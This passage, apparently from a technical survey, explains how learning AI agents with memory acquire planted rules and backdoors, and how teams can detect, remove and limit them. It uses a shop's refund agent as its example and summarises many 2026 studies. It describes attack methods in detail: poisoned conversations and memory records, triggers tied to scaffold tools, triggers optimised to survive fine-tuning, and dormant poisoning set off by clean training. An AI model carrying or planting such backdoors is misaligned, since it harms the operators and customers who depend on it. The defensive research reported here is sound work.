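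The LessWrong post expresses cautious optimism that ordinary tests, without simulated memories, will be enough for agents whose updates are bounded and stored as text. That is reasonable if the concern is that the agent's goals will drift over time, but less so if the concern is planted knowledge, because the refund rule is one line of text and would fit within almost any bound.

The post also suggests testing copies of the agent at regular intervals, though it says this would be expensive. Another problem, according to the Oxford article, is that a learning agent may learn from the tests and get better at passing them without getting any safer. A team can largely avoid this by testing a copy and then discarding it. Even then, if the team keeps only the updates that pass, it will tend over time to keep whatever its tests can't detect.

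The Oxford article describes a longer-term hope of checking the model's internal mechanisms instead of its answers. If researchers knew which 50 features made a model refuse harmful requests, a developer could check after every update that all 50 were still there. The article acknowledges that nobody has such tools yet. They would help the shop only if they also covered much more than refusals, because its agent can learn the false rule and still refuse everything it refused before.

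### Using the agent's real memory

Mallen's difficulty mainly affects a developer who tests before release. Once the agent is in use, the operator has the real memory, with all its chains of cause and effect, and can copy it into a test. The copy contains customers' details, so the test needs the same privacy controls as the live system. The test should also use simulated payments, and the operator should discard anything the agent saves during it.

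Testing an agent with an empty memory can mislead in either direction. The agent can look more vulnerable than it would be in use, as the hospital experiment by Sunil and colleagues showed. The test would also miss a planted rule, because the rule wouldn't be there. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* therefore asks researchers who make security claims to state how they built the agent's history.

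Running the same test with and without memory helps locate a fault. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compares eight memory designs with an agent that has no memory, over long histories that include about 4,000 interactions with a simulated university registrar. The histories contain no attacks, so the comparison also tests whether ordinary work can make an agent less safe. If the shop's agent refunds the dented toaster without a return only when its memory is on, the manager should look in the memory. If it also does so with the memory off, the fault lies elsewhere, perhaps in the weights or a skill.

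*DriftGuard* (2026) also tries to measure how much each retrieved record contributed to a change in behaviour. The simplest way is to replay the failed task with one record removed at a time, which takes three replays for an agent that fetches three records. This can fail when several planted records agree, because removing one leaves the others to produce the same refund. The tester would then have to remove records in groups.

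### Why average scores miss a backdoor

Suppose the shop's agent gets 90% of its test cases right, and 2% of the cases concern damaged goods. If it learns the false refund rule and gets every damaged-goods case wrong, its score falls by at most two percentage points. With 500 cases, two runs of an unchanged agent could easily differ by that much. Scoring each subject separately would expose the plain rule, because the score for damaged goods would drop to zero.

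Testing the agent after each update wouldn't expose the version that depends on a detail of the order. The agent would appear normal to the tester, as in the rating and trajectory studies, where general scores barely changed.

Two 2026 papers confirm this for agents that can run commands on a computer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker poisons the text from which a model first learns language, and the developer then trains the model into an agent on clean data. After the initial training, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean model averaged 58.3%. The finished agents never ran the attacker's command on a standard set of ordinary requests. When the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, the agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of the prompts.

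In *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), the attacker publishes a coding model with a backdoor. For the smaller of the two models tested, planting the backdoor lowered the score on one benchmark from 31.0% to 24.1%. A short period of further training on clean tasks then raised the score to 35.6%, above the original model's, and the backdoor still worked in 96.2% of tests. A team choosing between the original and the poisoned version by score would have picked the poisoned one. The temporary drop wouldn't have proved that the model was poisoned either, since fine-tuning small coding models on clean data can also lower their scores by several points.

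### Why the behaviour doesn't leak

Testing an agent on ordinary tasks can expose a crude backdoor. If every poisoned example shows an agent reading a tool's output and then running the attacker's command, the model may link the command to tool outputs in general and run it even when the trigger is absent.

Syros and colleagues tried to prevent this by pairing each poisoned example with a near-identical copy that had no trigger and continued normally. The trigger is the only consistent difference, so the model has to use it to predict which action comes next. In tests on unfamiliar code, the models ran the command without the trigger in only one of 12 set-ups, where they did so in 5% of trials on average. Those figures alone don't show how much the matched copies contributed, but they are consistent with Clarke and colleagues' finding that clean data can confine a planted behaviour to its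 trigger.

A backdoor can also depend on the agent's surroundings. Syros and colleagues trained one to work only when the scaffold offered the model a particular tool. With the tool available, the attack succeeded in 62.8% of tests on the smaller model and 95.0% on the larger one. When they removed the tool or ran the model in a different scaffold, it never succeeded. A team that tests its agent in a simplified scaffold, with fewer tools than the live one, could therefore miss a backdoor even if the tests include the right trigger.

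### Random tests and targeted ones

Suppose that one input in 100,000 sets off the planted behaviour, and that the behaviour always appears when it should. If f is that share, the chance that n random tests find it at least once is

P(found) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Random tests | Chance of finding the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63.2% |
| 300,000 | 95.0% |

At ten cents a test, the tester must spend about $30,000 on each update to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour. If the behaviour appears only half the time when the trigger is present, as with the backdoors that Luo and colleagues planted in skills, the number of tests doubles to about 600,000 and the cost to about $60,000.

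After 10,000 random tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the behaviour affects fewer than about one input in 3,300. An agent that handles two million queries a week could still give about 600 bad answers in that time.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the trigger appears in ordinary traffic. An attacker can choose a trigger that no honest customer would mention, and then no number of random tests drawn from past conversations would find it.

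Targeted tests avoid most of this cost by trying likely conditions on purpose. Their chance of success is roughly

P(found) = g × [ 1 − (1 − a)ᵐ ]

where g is the chance that the real trigger is on the tester's list, a is how often the behaviour appears when the trigger is present, and m is the number of times the tester tries each item. If a is 45.6%, the rate for one of the skill backdoors, five tries find it about 95% of the time, provided that it is on the list. Beyond that, more repeats barely help, and the tester should work on the list.

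Lelle's batteries of phrases also depended on a good list. A team that trained its own agent has an advantage, because an attacker who plants a backdoor through conversations usually has to put the trigger in them, and the team has those conversations. It could take every unusual detail from the ones that ended in a refund without a return, and add each detail to an ordinary complaint. Trying each of 400 details five times would take 2,000 tests. But if the trigger is a combination of two details, there are 79,800 pairs, and trying each five times would take 399,000 tests, more than the random search needed.

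Running each complaint with and without the detail makes the results easier to judge, because an unusual postcode or voucher shouldn't affect whether the customer has to return a toaster. If the update is text, the team can write tests directly from the lines that changed, such as tests on damaged goods when the update adds a skill about them.

The tester also has to guess which behaviour to look for and where it will appear. In the Kerkoporta attack, the agent can run the harmful command alongside its normal work and leave it out of its final reply. *AgentCanary* (2026) therefore records each tool call and its result, together with changes to files, running processes and network traffic. The shop's tester would likewise check the simulated payment system as well as what the agent told the customer.

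Testing each prompt only once can miss a weak backdoor. Hu and colleagues also tested a trigger made of rare characters. The final 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries for 10.5% of the prompts. With one try per prompt, it would on average have run the command for between 0.3% and 10.5% of the prompts, depending on how often it did so for each affected prompt.

### Following the agent from planting to harm

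A planted rule may do nothing for many tasks after the agent learns it. In one example from *ASEval* (2026), a testing system for agents, the user asked each agent to read a poisoned project file and save its conventions to memory. All eleven agents tested did so. At the fourth turn they wrote a routine summary that leaked nothing, so a test that stopped there would have passed them all. At the fifth, the user asked for an ordinary guide for new staff, and every agent put passwords and connection details in it.

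In the largest study of this delay, researchers at the University of Regina and the University of Calgary, including Calgary's Hadis Karimipour, examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attack trajectories on agents with memory. The attacks were of four types: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. The lead author describes the study in an article that Stuff republished from The Conversation.

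Backdoor triggering and slow drift were the types that could get past checks on individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions. A backdoor can do this because every step before the trigger is normal. In slow drift, each step may be only slightly worse than the one before. The shop's agent might first waive returns for broken glass, then for anything fragile, then for anything cheap, and a reviewer who compared each decision with the previous one could approve them all.

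Following the whole sequence also showed that some attacks looked more worrying at one stage and less worrying at the next before they took effect. So a team can't assume the danger has passed when suspicious behaviour fades after a few tasks.

The study's conclusion is convincing, but the article gives no figures for how often step-by-step checks missed each type, or for how much better whole-sequence checks did. All 2,614 trajectories contained attacks, so they can't show how often a whole-sequence check would falsely flag an honest agent.

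That rate could be high. *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection* (Leong, 2026) found that when the agent read its memory through a visible tool call, an attack could succeed only if the agent read the stored rule before sending the email. But many legitimate tasks follow the same order, which is why the detector mentioned earlier raised many false alarms.

A staged test avoids some of this problem because the tester knows what was planted. A team could reuse the four-session design from *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, as long as the last session gives the agent a chance to cause the harm. In that paper's tests, GPT-5.4 looked safe until it had an email to send. The shop should therefore end its test with a complaint that the agent can settle by paying.

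### A testing schedule

None of these studies tests a complete schedule, so the one below is a suggestion based on their results. It assumes an agent like the shop's, which can issue refunds and learns from every customer.

| When | What to test | What should stop learning |
|---|---|---|
| At every update, before it goes live if possible | About 50 fixed cases on payments, address changes and private data; new cases written from whatever changed | The agent repeatedly breaks a written policy in any case |
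| Every week | The full capability and safety tests, scored by subject; paired complaints that differ in one detail; staged tests over several sessions | A subject's score falls and stays down on a rerun; a harmless detail changes a payment; total drift passes its limit |
| Every few months, and after any change of model, tools or scaffold | Attacks by people who know the defences and have many attempts | An attack plants a rule that still causes a payment in a later session |

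All tests should run in the same scaffold as the live agent, with the same tools and a copy of its current memory. An agent that saves records all day can't run 50 test cases every time it saves one, so the shop could hold new records back and test them together each night. Until then, the agent would work from yesterday's memory.

Each week, the team should compare the agent with both last week's version and the last version that passed a full test. If the team compares it only with last week's version and accepts a change of one percentage point each time, the agent's test results could change by 30 percentage points in 30 weeks without a warning.

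A single wrong refund shouldn't stop the agent's learning, because even a healthy agent that errs in 1% of runs has about a 39% chance of making at least one error in 50 test cases. The team can run the failed case ten more times and stop learning if three or more of those runs go wrong. An agent with a 1% error rate would reach that threshold in about one of every 9,000 sets of ten runs, whereas an agent that follows a planted rule half the time would reach it in about 95% of them.

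A team that checks scores on 20 subjects at each update, and reacts to any drop that chance would produce one time in 20, will get a false alarm on about 64% of its updates. People soon ignore an alarm like that. It would be better to retest the subject with fresh cases before reacting to a drop.

The team should also check whether the agent has become too strict. If it starts refusing refunds to customers who have returned their goods, it will still pass every test for false refunds.

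When a test fails, stopping the agent's learning keeps it from adding to the planted rule, but the rule stays in use. The agent may keep paying out under it until someone removes the rule.

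## Removing planted knowledge

Once the shop has stopped its agent from learning, it can remove the false refund rule in four ways. It can delete the record that holds the rule, delete everything the agent derived from that record, restore an earlier version of the agent, or train the model further on clean data.

| Choice | What it needs | What it costs in honest learning | How its failure shows |
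|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the record | The identity of the record | Very little | The agent still follows the rule, or starts again after its next round of extraction |
| Delete everything derived from it | A log of what fed into what | Often a great deal, because a lesson may draw on many sources | Something missing from the log, such as an adapter, keeps the rule alive |
| Return to an earlier version | A full copy from before the planting, and the date of the planting | Everything learned since, unless the team can replay it | The agent learns the rule again from material in the restored copy |
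| Train on clean data | Access to the weights, and data that bears on the rule | Sometimes part of the model's ability at other tasks | Ordinary tests pass, but the trigger still works |

### Deleting the record

The team first has to find the planted record. *MemAudit* (2026) describes a method for doing this after someone has noticed the harm. The method estimates how the outcome would have changed without each record, looks for structurally unusual records, and ranks the suspicious records. It needs no list of known malicious records and substantially reduced the success of the MINJA attack.

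A team can also delete by source. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for agents' memory operations, compares seven ways of cleaning a poisoned memory. Deleting every entry from an untrusted source did best, scoring 0.64 on the paper's recovery measure. Content detectors, which tend to miss false facts that sound plausible, scored 0.036, close to doing nothing. The developers ran this test on their own provenance field. For the shop, this method would mean deleting every entry that came from a customer, because every customer is an untrusted source.

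No automatic method in that comparison could cleanly remove an instruction embedded in an otherwise honest record from a trusted source. *memorywire* sets such entries aside for a person to review. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* proposes gradually weakening suspicious records while reinforcing honest ones, though a weakened refund rule might still cost the shop money until it faded completely.

Some memory systems mark an outdated fact as invalid instead of deleting it, so that an auditor can see what the agent knew on a given date. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether five memory systems stop returning such facts. They stored a revoked policy, such as one that let a single operator transfer up to a million dollars, together with the stricter policy that replaced it. Then they asked an ordinary question and had each of nine models choose an action.

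No system enforced the revocation in every case. The systems sometimes failed to record it, sometimes recorded it but hid it from the application, and sometimes displayed the revocation mark but still returned the fact. Two systems returned both the revoked policy and the current one. They ranked the revoked policy higher in every scenario, and the agents took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The model receives the text of each record but not the revocation mark, so it can't tell which policy is current.

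Most of these policies had once been genuine, but the same problem would apply to a planted rule that the manager has marked as invalid. The shop should therefore search the memory with ordinary complaints before and after deleting the refund rule, to check that the rule no longer comes up. If a search didn't find the rule before the deletion, it can't show whether the deletion worked.

### Deleting what the agent made from it

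Suppose the kettle conversation fed two lessons, and the agent's developers used both lessons to produce a skill and an adapter.

| Item | What it came from | After the shop deletes only the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation: a customer gets a refund and keeps a cracked kettle | The attacker | Gone |
| Lesson 1: customers with damaged goods want their money at once | The conversation and 30 honest ones | Still in memory |
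| Lesson 2: the shop has no use for damaged goods | The conversation | Still in memory |
| Skill: how to handle damaged goods | Both lessons | Still in use |
| Adapter: this week's weight changes | Both lessons and 10,000 other examples | Still in use, and nobody can read it |

If the shop deletes the skill as well, the agent can write it again from the two lessons. If it deletes the lessons too, the adapter trained on them remains. The adapter doesn't store the rule as a line of text that the shop could delete, so the shop has to go back to the previous adapter and retrain without the two lessons. By then the agent may also have saved records of refunds it gave under the rule, which result from the same conversation.

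In the SkillJack tests, deleting the source trajectories barely changed how often the system selected a harmful skill. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* reports a similar result from Shang and colleagues, who studied agents that wrote skills over many rounds. Removing the harmful source skills recovered little of the lost performance. Removing all their descendants recovered more of it, but not all, even with perfect knowledge of which skills to remove.

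Deleting every descendant can also destroy most of what an agent has learned. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) measures this under a cautious rule that treats a memory as derived from every text the model could see while writing it. On average, each derived memory had 24.8 direct parents, and 167.1 original sources when traced through the summaries the model had retrieved. Deleting one conversational turn erased an average of 58.2 derived memories. Deleting a random 1% of turns erased 74.8% of all derived memories, and deleting 5% erased almost all of them.

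If the team deletes each turn with probability p, a memory that depends on f turns survives with a probability of about

(1 − p)^f

When 1% of turns are deleted (p = 1%), a memory that depends on 4 turns survives 96% of the time, and one that depends on 167 turns survives 19% of the time. Showing the model less text at once therefore preserves more memories. In a further test on two conversations, the model extracted facts from four turns at a time without looking at older memories. Deleting 1% of the turns then erased 3.9% of the derived memories, down from 64.4%.

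The surviving memories were also more useful when the model had worked in short windows. According to the survey, the agent's score on questions about the conversations fell only from 31.8 to 30.7 after the deletion, compared with a fall from 27.8 to 13.8 when the model had summarised whole sessions. However, a model that sees four turns at a time can't compare one customer's case with another's, and such comparisons are much of the reason for extraction.

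The shop can often rebuild a lesson instead of losing it. Lesson 1 has 30 honest sources, so the agent can rewrite it from those. The survey describes a product, Zep Agent Skills, that does something similar. When someone deletes a trajectory that a skill relies on, the product withdraws the skill from search until it has been repaired. The shop should also keep a copy of whatever it removes, somewhere the agent can't reach, because it may need the attacker's conversation to find other items with the same origin.

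### Returning to an earlier version

Restoring an old copy of the agent removes the memories, skills and weights that came later, whether or not anyone knows how they are related. To do this properly, and to recover the honest learning afterwards, the shop needs a log that holds:

- for every memory record, lesson and skill, its version and date, who supplied the material, and every text that the model saw while writing it;
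- for every weight update, the training examples and a copy of the weights from before;
- for every payment or other outside action, the version of the agent and the records it used;
- every deletion and change of access rights since each saved copy.

*MemLineage* describes one way to keep the first part of this log. Each memory entry gets a cryptographic signature in a tamper-evident log, so later changes to it are detectable. The signature shows who wrote an entry but not what the writer relied on, so the system also keeps a graph that links each entry to its sources. It weights each link by how much the source seems to have contributed. This avoids treating everything in the model's input as a full source, but according to the survey, the system's guarantee fails if an important link's weight falls below the threshold.

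The last item on the list matters because an old copy can bring back things that the shop has deleted since. The survey defines a correct rollback as

L(rollback(Mₜ, t₀)) = Pₜ( L(M_t₀) )

Here Mₜ is the current memory, M_t₀ is the memory at the earlier date, L selects the part the agent uses, and Pₜ applies today's deletions and access rules. Without Pₜ, a rollback could restore an address a customer had asked the shop to delete, or a planted record a reviewer had removed.

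Rollback also depends on when the knowledge was planted. Suppose the attacker's conversation arrived on 3 March, the agent extracted the lessons on 1 April and wrote the skill on 12 April, and the shop noticed its losses on 20 May.

| Copy restored | What it contains | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Conversation, lessons and skill | The agent keeps paying out |
| 10 April | Conversation and lessons | The agent writes the skill again |
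| 15 March | Conversation | The agent extracts the lessons again |
| 1 March | None of these | The agent is clean but has lost 80 days of learning |

If the shop knew only that the planting happened in the past 90 days, with every day equally likely, it would have to restore a copy from 81 days ago to be 90% sure the copy was clean. It might not have one that old.

The shop can narrow the search by testing its 90 nightly copies of the agent. It gives a damaged-goods complaint to the middle copy, discards the half that can't contain the change, and repeats, which takes about seven rounds. This finds only the day the agent began to break the policy, 12 April, when the skill appeared. A copy from 11 April would pass the test and still hold both lessons, so the shop needs the log to trace the skill back to 3 March. If the rule is a backdoor with an unknown trigger, the search fails because every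 copy passes the test.

After restoring the copy from 1 March, the shop could replay the honest conversations since then so that the agent learns from them again. It would have to leave out the attacker's conversation and any in which the agent gave refunds under the false rule. Rollback does not recover the money paid out in those refunds.

### Training on clean data

Many teams would prefer to train the model further so that new data overwrites the old, but this can fail. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) found that some backdoors persisted through ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour). *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as showing that adversarial training may teach a model to recognise its trigger better instead of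 removing the behaviour.

Later work suggests that whether a backdoor survives depends on both the backdoor and the clean data. In *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents*, Lee, Patil and colleagues (2026) planted Sleeper Agents-style backdoors in three small models and then trained them on school maths. The models gave harmful responses in 61.5% to 67.0% of tests before the maths training and in 63.5% to 74.5% after it. In *AutoBackdoor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used an agent to write natural-sounding triggers, and report that fine-tuning, pruning and other standard defences often left the backdoors' success rates above 60%. One planted behaviour was to recommend a particular brand, much like the covert advertising Microsoft found.

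Clean training can remove simpler backdoors. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) used rare words as the trigger for a backdoor in a task of classifying sentences as positive or negative. Clean training on the same task cut the attack's success rate from 46% to 0% on one model and from 87% to 4% on another, but only from 100% to 70% on the smallest. Even clean data from the right task may not remove a backdoor, since the agent backdoors that Boisvert and colleagues planted survived it.

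### Four outcomes of trying to overwrite a backdoor

Huang and colleagues studied an approach for a defender who doesn't know the trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to stop responding to that trigger, in the hope that this also removes the unknown backdoor.

The 115 experiments used Qwen3-8B in simulated office, banking and everyday tasks. The triggers included the user's location, network address and language, and the attacker's actions included transferring money and deleting files. The table shows the state of the original backdoor after the defender planted the second one, but before any unlearning.

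| Outcome | What happens when the original trigger appears | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | The attacker's action occurs at most 5% of the time, and the defender's doesn't replace it | About 56% |
| Partial survival | The attacker's action occurs between 5% and 15% of the time | 10 |
| Persistence | The attacker's action occurs more than 15% of the time | 15 |
| Rerouting | The agent performs the action from the defender's backdoor instead | 19 |

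The last three rows total 44 experiments, which is 38% of 115, but the paper gives the remainder as about 44%. Roughly seven experiments are unaccounted for.

A tester who checks only whether the agent still sends money can easily mistake rerouting for successful removal, because the payments stop even though the trigger still controls the agent. When both backdoors used the same type of trigger, such as two locations, the original always either disappeared or rerouted.

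The unlearning step then removed most of what remained of the original attack. When the researchers trained the model to ignore the defender's trigger and complete the user's task, the attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When they trained it to point out the trigger and refuse the action, the rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18. An attacker can resist this defence by planting several backdoors together. When a model had two to four, planting the defender's backdoor erased only about 36% of them, although unlearning the defender's backdoor cleared 19 of 21 in a further test.

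These results are encouraging, but they don't come from ordinary clean training. The defender's data contained triggers and taught the model how to respond to them. That may be why the training worked, perhaps by teaching the model in general not to let an odd detail override the user's task. In the case where Huang and colleagues examined the model's internals, traces of the original trigger remained in the middle layers after the behaviour had gone. All the experiments used one model, and nobody had designed the backdoors to survive this training.

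### A backdoor built to survive training

Cui and colleagues did design a backdoor, P-Trojan, to survive. Their attacker trains and publishes a model but cannot control what users do with it afterwards.

Training moves the weights a small step against the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest. Let g_c be the gradient for the clean task and g_b the gradient for the backdoor. A clean training step of size η changes the backdoor's error by about

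−η (g_b · g_c)

If the backdoor gradient g_b and the clean gradient g_c point in similar directions, their dot product g_b · g_c is positive, and the user's own clean training strengthens the backdoor by lowering its error too. Clean training erases the backdoor if the gradients point in opposite directions. P-Trojan therefore searches for trigger words that make the gradients as similar as possible, measured by cosine similarity at the model's last layer, and then plants the backdoor with those words.

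In one comparison, an ordinary trigger had a similarity of 0.20, and its success rate fell from 100% to 70% after clean training. The optimised trigger had a similarity of 0.60 and stayed at 100%. Even a similarity of 0.20 should help the attacker according to the formula, but the formula holds only for very small steps. Cui and colleagues derive a fuller bound with another term, which grows with the square of the total change in the weights and can outweigh the effect of a low similarity.

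In tests on three models with between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the attack still succeeded 99% to 100% of the time after clean training on the original task, and then on maths and coding with some of the original data mixed in. Without the original data, the success rate fell to 67% on the one model tested that way, but accuracy on the original task also fell, to about 81%. A team that mixes in old data to keep a skill may therefore keep the backdoor too, as with the image classifiers that Guo and colleagues attacked.

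P-Trojan planted a fixed refusal sentence, which is a much simpler behaviour than making a payment. Its attacker also controls the original training, so the threat comes from model suppliers, not the shop's customers. A detector that reads the model's activations caught 99% of inputs containing the trigger, but wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones.

### Training that brings out hidden behaviour

With dormant poisoning, clean training causes the harm. The attacker publishes a model that behaves safely, and the harmful behaviour appears only after somebody fine-tunes it on ordinary data. Lee and colleagues extend an earlier attack on chat models to agents. The attacker simulates the user's future training and minimises

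L(θ) = λ₁ L_safe(θ) + λ₂ L_harm(θ_ft) + λ₃ L_harm(θ + ε)

L_safe is low when the published weights θ produce safe actions. L_harm is low when the model produces the attacker's actions. The formula applies L_harm both to θ_ft, the weights after a few simulated training steps, and to θ with random noise ε added. The noise makes the attack work for kinds of training that the attacker didn't simulate. The λs balance the three aims.

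Two poisoned language agents took harmful actions in 1.0% and 0.3% of tests before fine-tuning, and in 98.7% and 97.3% after fine-tuning on ordinary examples of tool use. The behaviour also spread to tools that the attacker had never trained on, where one agent's rate of harmful actions rose from 27% to 89%. A team that downloaded such a model, tested it carefully and then trained it on clean data as a precaution would have activated the attack.

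The defence, LookAhead, uses the fact that the published model has to behave safely to avoid suspicion:

1. The team gives the model 50 harmful requests before training and saves its responses. The model also writes a harmless version of each request.
2. At every training step, the system estimates what the weights would be after the step.
3. It adds a penalty if the step would make a saved response less likely for the harmful request, or more likely for the harmless one. The second check keeps the model from refusing everything.

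LookAhead reduced harmful actions, averaged over two benchmarks, from as much as 93.9% with ordinary fine-tuning to at most 14.2%. The model with the 14.2% rate had scored 23.3% before any fine-tuning, so some of its remaining harmful behaviour was there from the start. LookAhead also reduced Sleeper Agents-style backdoors to between 0% and 6%. Over three rounds of training on different subjects, harmful responses stayed at or below 1.5% with LookAhead, compared with 73.0% at the end without it.

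LookAhead protects only the kinds of safe behaviour that its 50 requests cover. Lee and colleagues took the requests from public safety tests, which wouldn't include a shop's refund policy. They also describe LookAhead as suppressing planted behaviour during training, so a later round of training without the defence might still bring that behaviour out.

### When further training is a remedy

Further training can remove planted knowledge when the team knows what the agent learned and can contradict it directly. For the plain refund rule, the shop can train the agent on damaged-goods complaints in which it asks for the item back, then test it on new complaints. If the rule depends on a detail of the order and the shop knows the detail, many of the training examples should include it. Training only on examples without the detail may leave the backdoor in place or, as Clarke and colleagues found,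 tie it more tightly to its trigger.

If the trigger is unknown, a good score after clean training is weak evidence that the planted behaviour is gone, because both the training and the test may have missed it. The method that Huang and colleagues studied is a better choice in that case, though it has not yet been tested against an attacker who expects it. A team that fine-tunes a model from an outside supplier should also repeat its safety tests afterwards, even if the model did well on them before.

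If the operator has a copy of the weights from before the attack, retraining from that copy without the attacker's data is safer than trying to overwrite the planted rule. The operator also has to remove the rule from the agent's memory and skills before the agent starts learning again, or the next update can put it back into the new weights.

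## Limiting what the agent may learn and what a lesson may do

Removing the false refund rule doesn't change the process by which the agent learned it. Filters, weight inspections and tests will each miss some planted knowledge, so the shop also needs limits that work when nobody has noticed anything wrong. If the payment system rejects any refund until the warehouse has scanned the returned item, an agent that has learned the false rule may still repeat it to customers, but it can't send them money before the scan.

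The table lists seven limits in the order in which an update meets them.

| Limit | Effect on the refund rule | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance labels | The rule still counts as a customer's claim after extraction | Simulated attacks | Lessons from mixed sources lose most of their authority |
| Write permission by source | The agent can't save a policy that a customer supplied | Simulated attacks that adapt to the defence | The agent forgets useful things it has read |
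| Storing facts only | The record format has no place for a policy | No direct test | The agent can't learn better methods |
| Confirmation | Staff see the rule before the agent uses it | Simulated attacks, with models as reviewers | Staff time |
| Separation between users | The rule affects only the attacker's own conversations | Standard software practice; no direct test | Customers don't benefit from one another's cases |
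| Waiting period and trial | The rule reaches few customers at first | Standard software practice; one related experiment | Slower learning |
| Permission checks on actions | The payment fails without a return | Simulated attacks | Genuine exceptions need approval |

### Labels that survive extraction

When an agent summarises a web page, the summary can read like the user's own history. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. In one test, a small Qwen model wrote memories from simulated office tasks. In 99.0% of the attack cases, the memory presented outside content as the user's history or as something similarly authoritative. Only 8.3% of those attacks led to the harmful action, so a team that counted only successful attacks would have missed most of the problem.

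Their defence, PPMF, keeps the label outside the text. The platform records where each piece of material came from, and the model that writes the memory can't edit that record. When a memory combines several sources, each claim in it gets no more authority than the weakest source that supports it:

authority(claim) ≤ min authority(source), over all the sources that support the claim

An attacker gains nothing by writing "the manager has confirmed this" in a message, because PPMF reads only the platform's label.

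Labels that the model only reads are much weaker. When Xu and colleagues added readable notes on provenance but left out the check on actions, attacks on one set of memories succeeded 96.7% of the time, compared with 86.7% without the notes. Written warnings worked better in *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026), which tested agents that receive messages from other agents. A strong warning that such messages were untrusted lowered the share of attacks that the model failed to refuse by 56 to 61 percentage points. The warning helped less when the attacker made the message appear to come from the local user. A memory of past success or failure had a larger effect than any warning, and a remembered success made the model more likely to comply, which helps an attacker who plants false success stories.

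If an agent summarises a lot, the weakest-source rule can give the lowest label to most of what it has learned. In the deletion study described earlier, an average derived memory had about 167 original sources. If 1% of sources are untrusted and spread at random, a memory with 167 sources has about an 81% chance of including at least one untrusted source.

*MemLineage* tries to reduce this drawback by passing on an untrusted label only through links that seem strong enough. But the label can be lost when the agent repeatedly summarises its own summaries. If the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link is 0.7 times as strong as the one before, the fifth has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. That is below a threshold of 0.3, so the system drops the label and treats the memory as trusted. A script supplied these weights, so the test shows how the failure happens but not how often.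 Passing the label through every recorded link prevents this failure but marks more memories as untrusted. Another setting blocks sensitive actions that rely on a memory with no recorded source, but it also blocks reminders that the user saved directly.

### Deciding who may write

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tests limits on memory against an attacker who adapts to them. The attacker sends a crafted email that plants a record in an email assistant's memory. When the user later mentions a topic such as their taxes or health, the assistant emails the attacker what they said. For each topic, defence and type of memory, a search program tried up to 320 versions of the email. The researchers then tested the best version on new cases, with 100 harmless sessions between the email and the user's mention of the topic.

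The table shows the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Usefulness is the average success rate, on seven kinds of ordinary task, of an assistant that searches its past conversations by vector.

| Defence | Attack success across memory types | Usefulness | What stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% to 100% | 99% | |
| Store only the user's messages | 5% to 10% | 89% | Recalling the assistant's own earlier suggestions |
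| Store nothing from a session that opened the inbox | 0% to 5% | 71% | Recalling anything learned in those sessions |
| Cut each record to 80 characters | 20% to 85% | 89% | Scattered losses |
| Label memories and block sending after an untrusted one | 0% | 71% | Replying to email after reading it |

Both scores of 71% come from five kinds of task that still work and two that fail completely. The last defence would do little harm to an assistant that never sends email, but it would make one that mainly answers email useless.

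Storing only the user's messages should have stopped the attack, since no text from the email would reach the memory. The attack still sometimes succeeded, but some of those successes may have a cause other than memory, because an assistant with no memory also leaked data in 5% of trials.

In these tests, the user is honest and the danger comes from outside text. The shop's users are customers, and one of them is the attacker. If its agent stored only users' messages, it would keep the false refund rule and discard its own correct replies. The shop should instead decide who can write to the agent's memory on each subject. A customer can supply her address and her account of the damage, but only staff can supply the refund policy.

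### Storing facts without rules

An agent could also store only facts, not instructions. This would stop the fake compliance memo that Leong used. It wouldn't reliably stop the refund rule, because "the shop does not want damaged goods back" is a factual claim, although a false one.

A fixed record format works better than asking the model to tell facts from instructions. The shop could allow fields for the order number, the item, the reported damage and the amount paid, with no field for general policy and no free text, so an attacker would have nowhere to put the rule. But a true record that a customer got a refund and kept the kettle could still give the agent an example to copy, so the shop might also need to leave out how each case ended.

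The 80-character limit that Das and colleagues tested is a rougher way to restrict content. It did not help an assistant that kept an explicit list of memories, where attacks still succeeded 85% of the time. The refund rule is only about 50 characters long, so it would fit within the limit.

A strict format also prevents much of the learning the shop wants. An agent that stores only order details can't record that customers calm down faster when it apologises before asking for photographs.

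### Confirmation for sensitive lessons

For subjects such as payments, a person can approve a lesson before the agent uses it. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system built around this step. The main agent can't read untrusted records, only references to them, and a separate model without tools searches their contents. When the agent needs the content itself, a confirmation screen shows the exact text, its source and the user's original instruction, and a person or a model decides whether to release the text.

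Jiang and colleagues prove two guarantees for this design, and they checked the core of the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. The first is that every value that reaches a sensitive tool is one that the user typed or approved for that tool. The second is that untrusted text that stays hidden can affect the agent only through what the confirmation screen shows. They observed no successful attacks on Trojan Hippo when models did the confirming.

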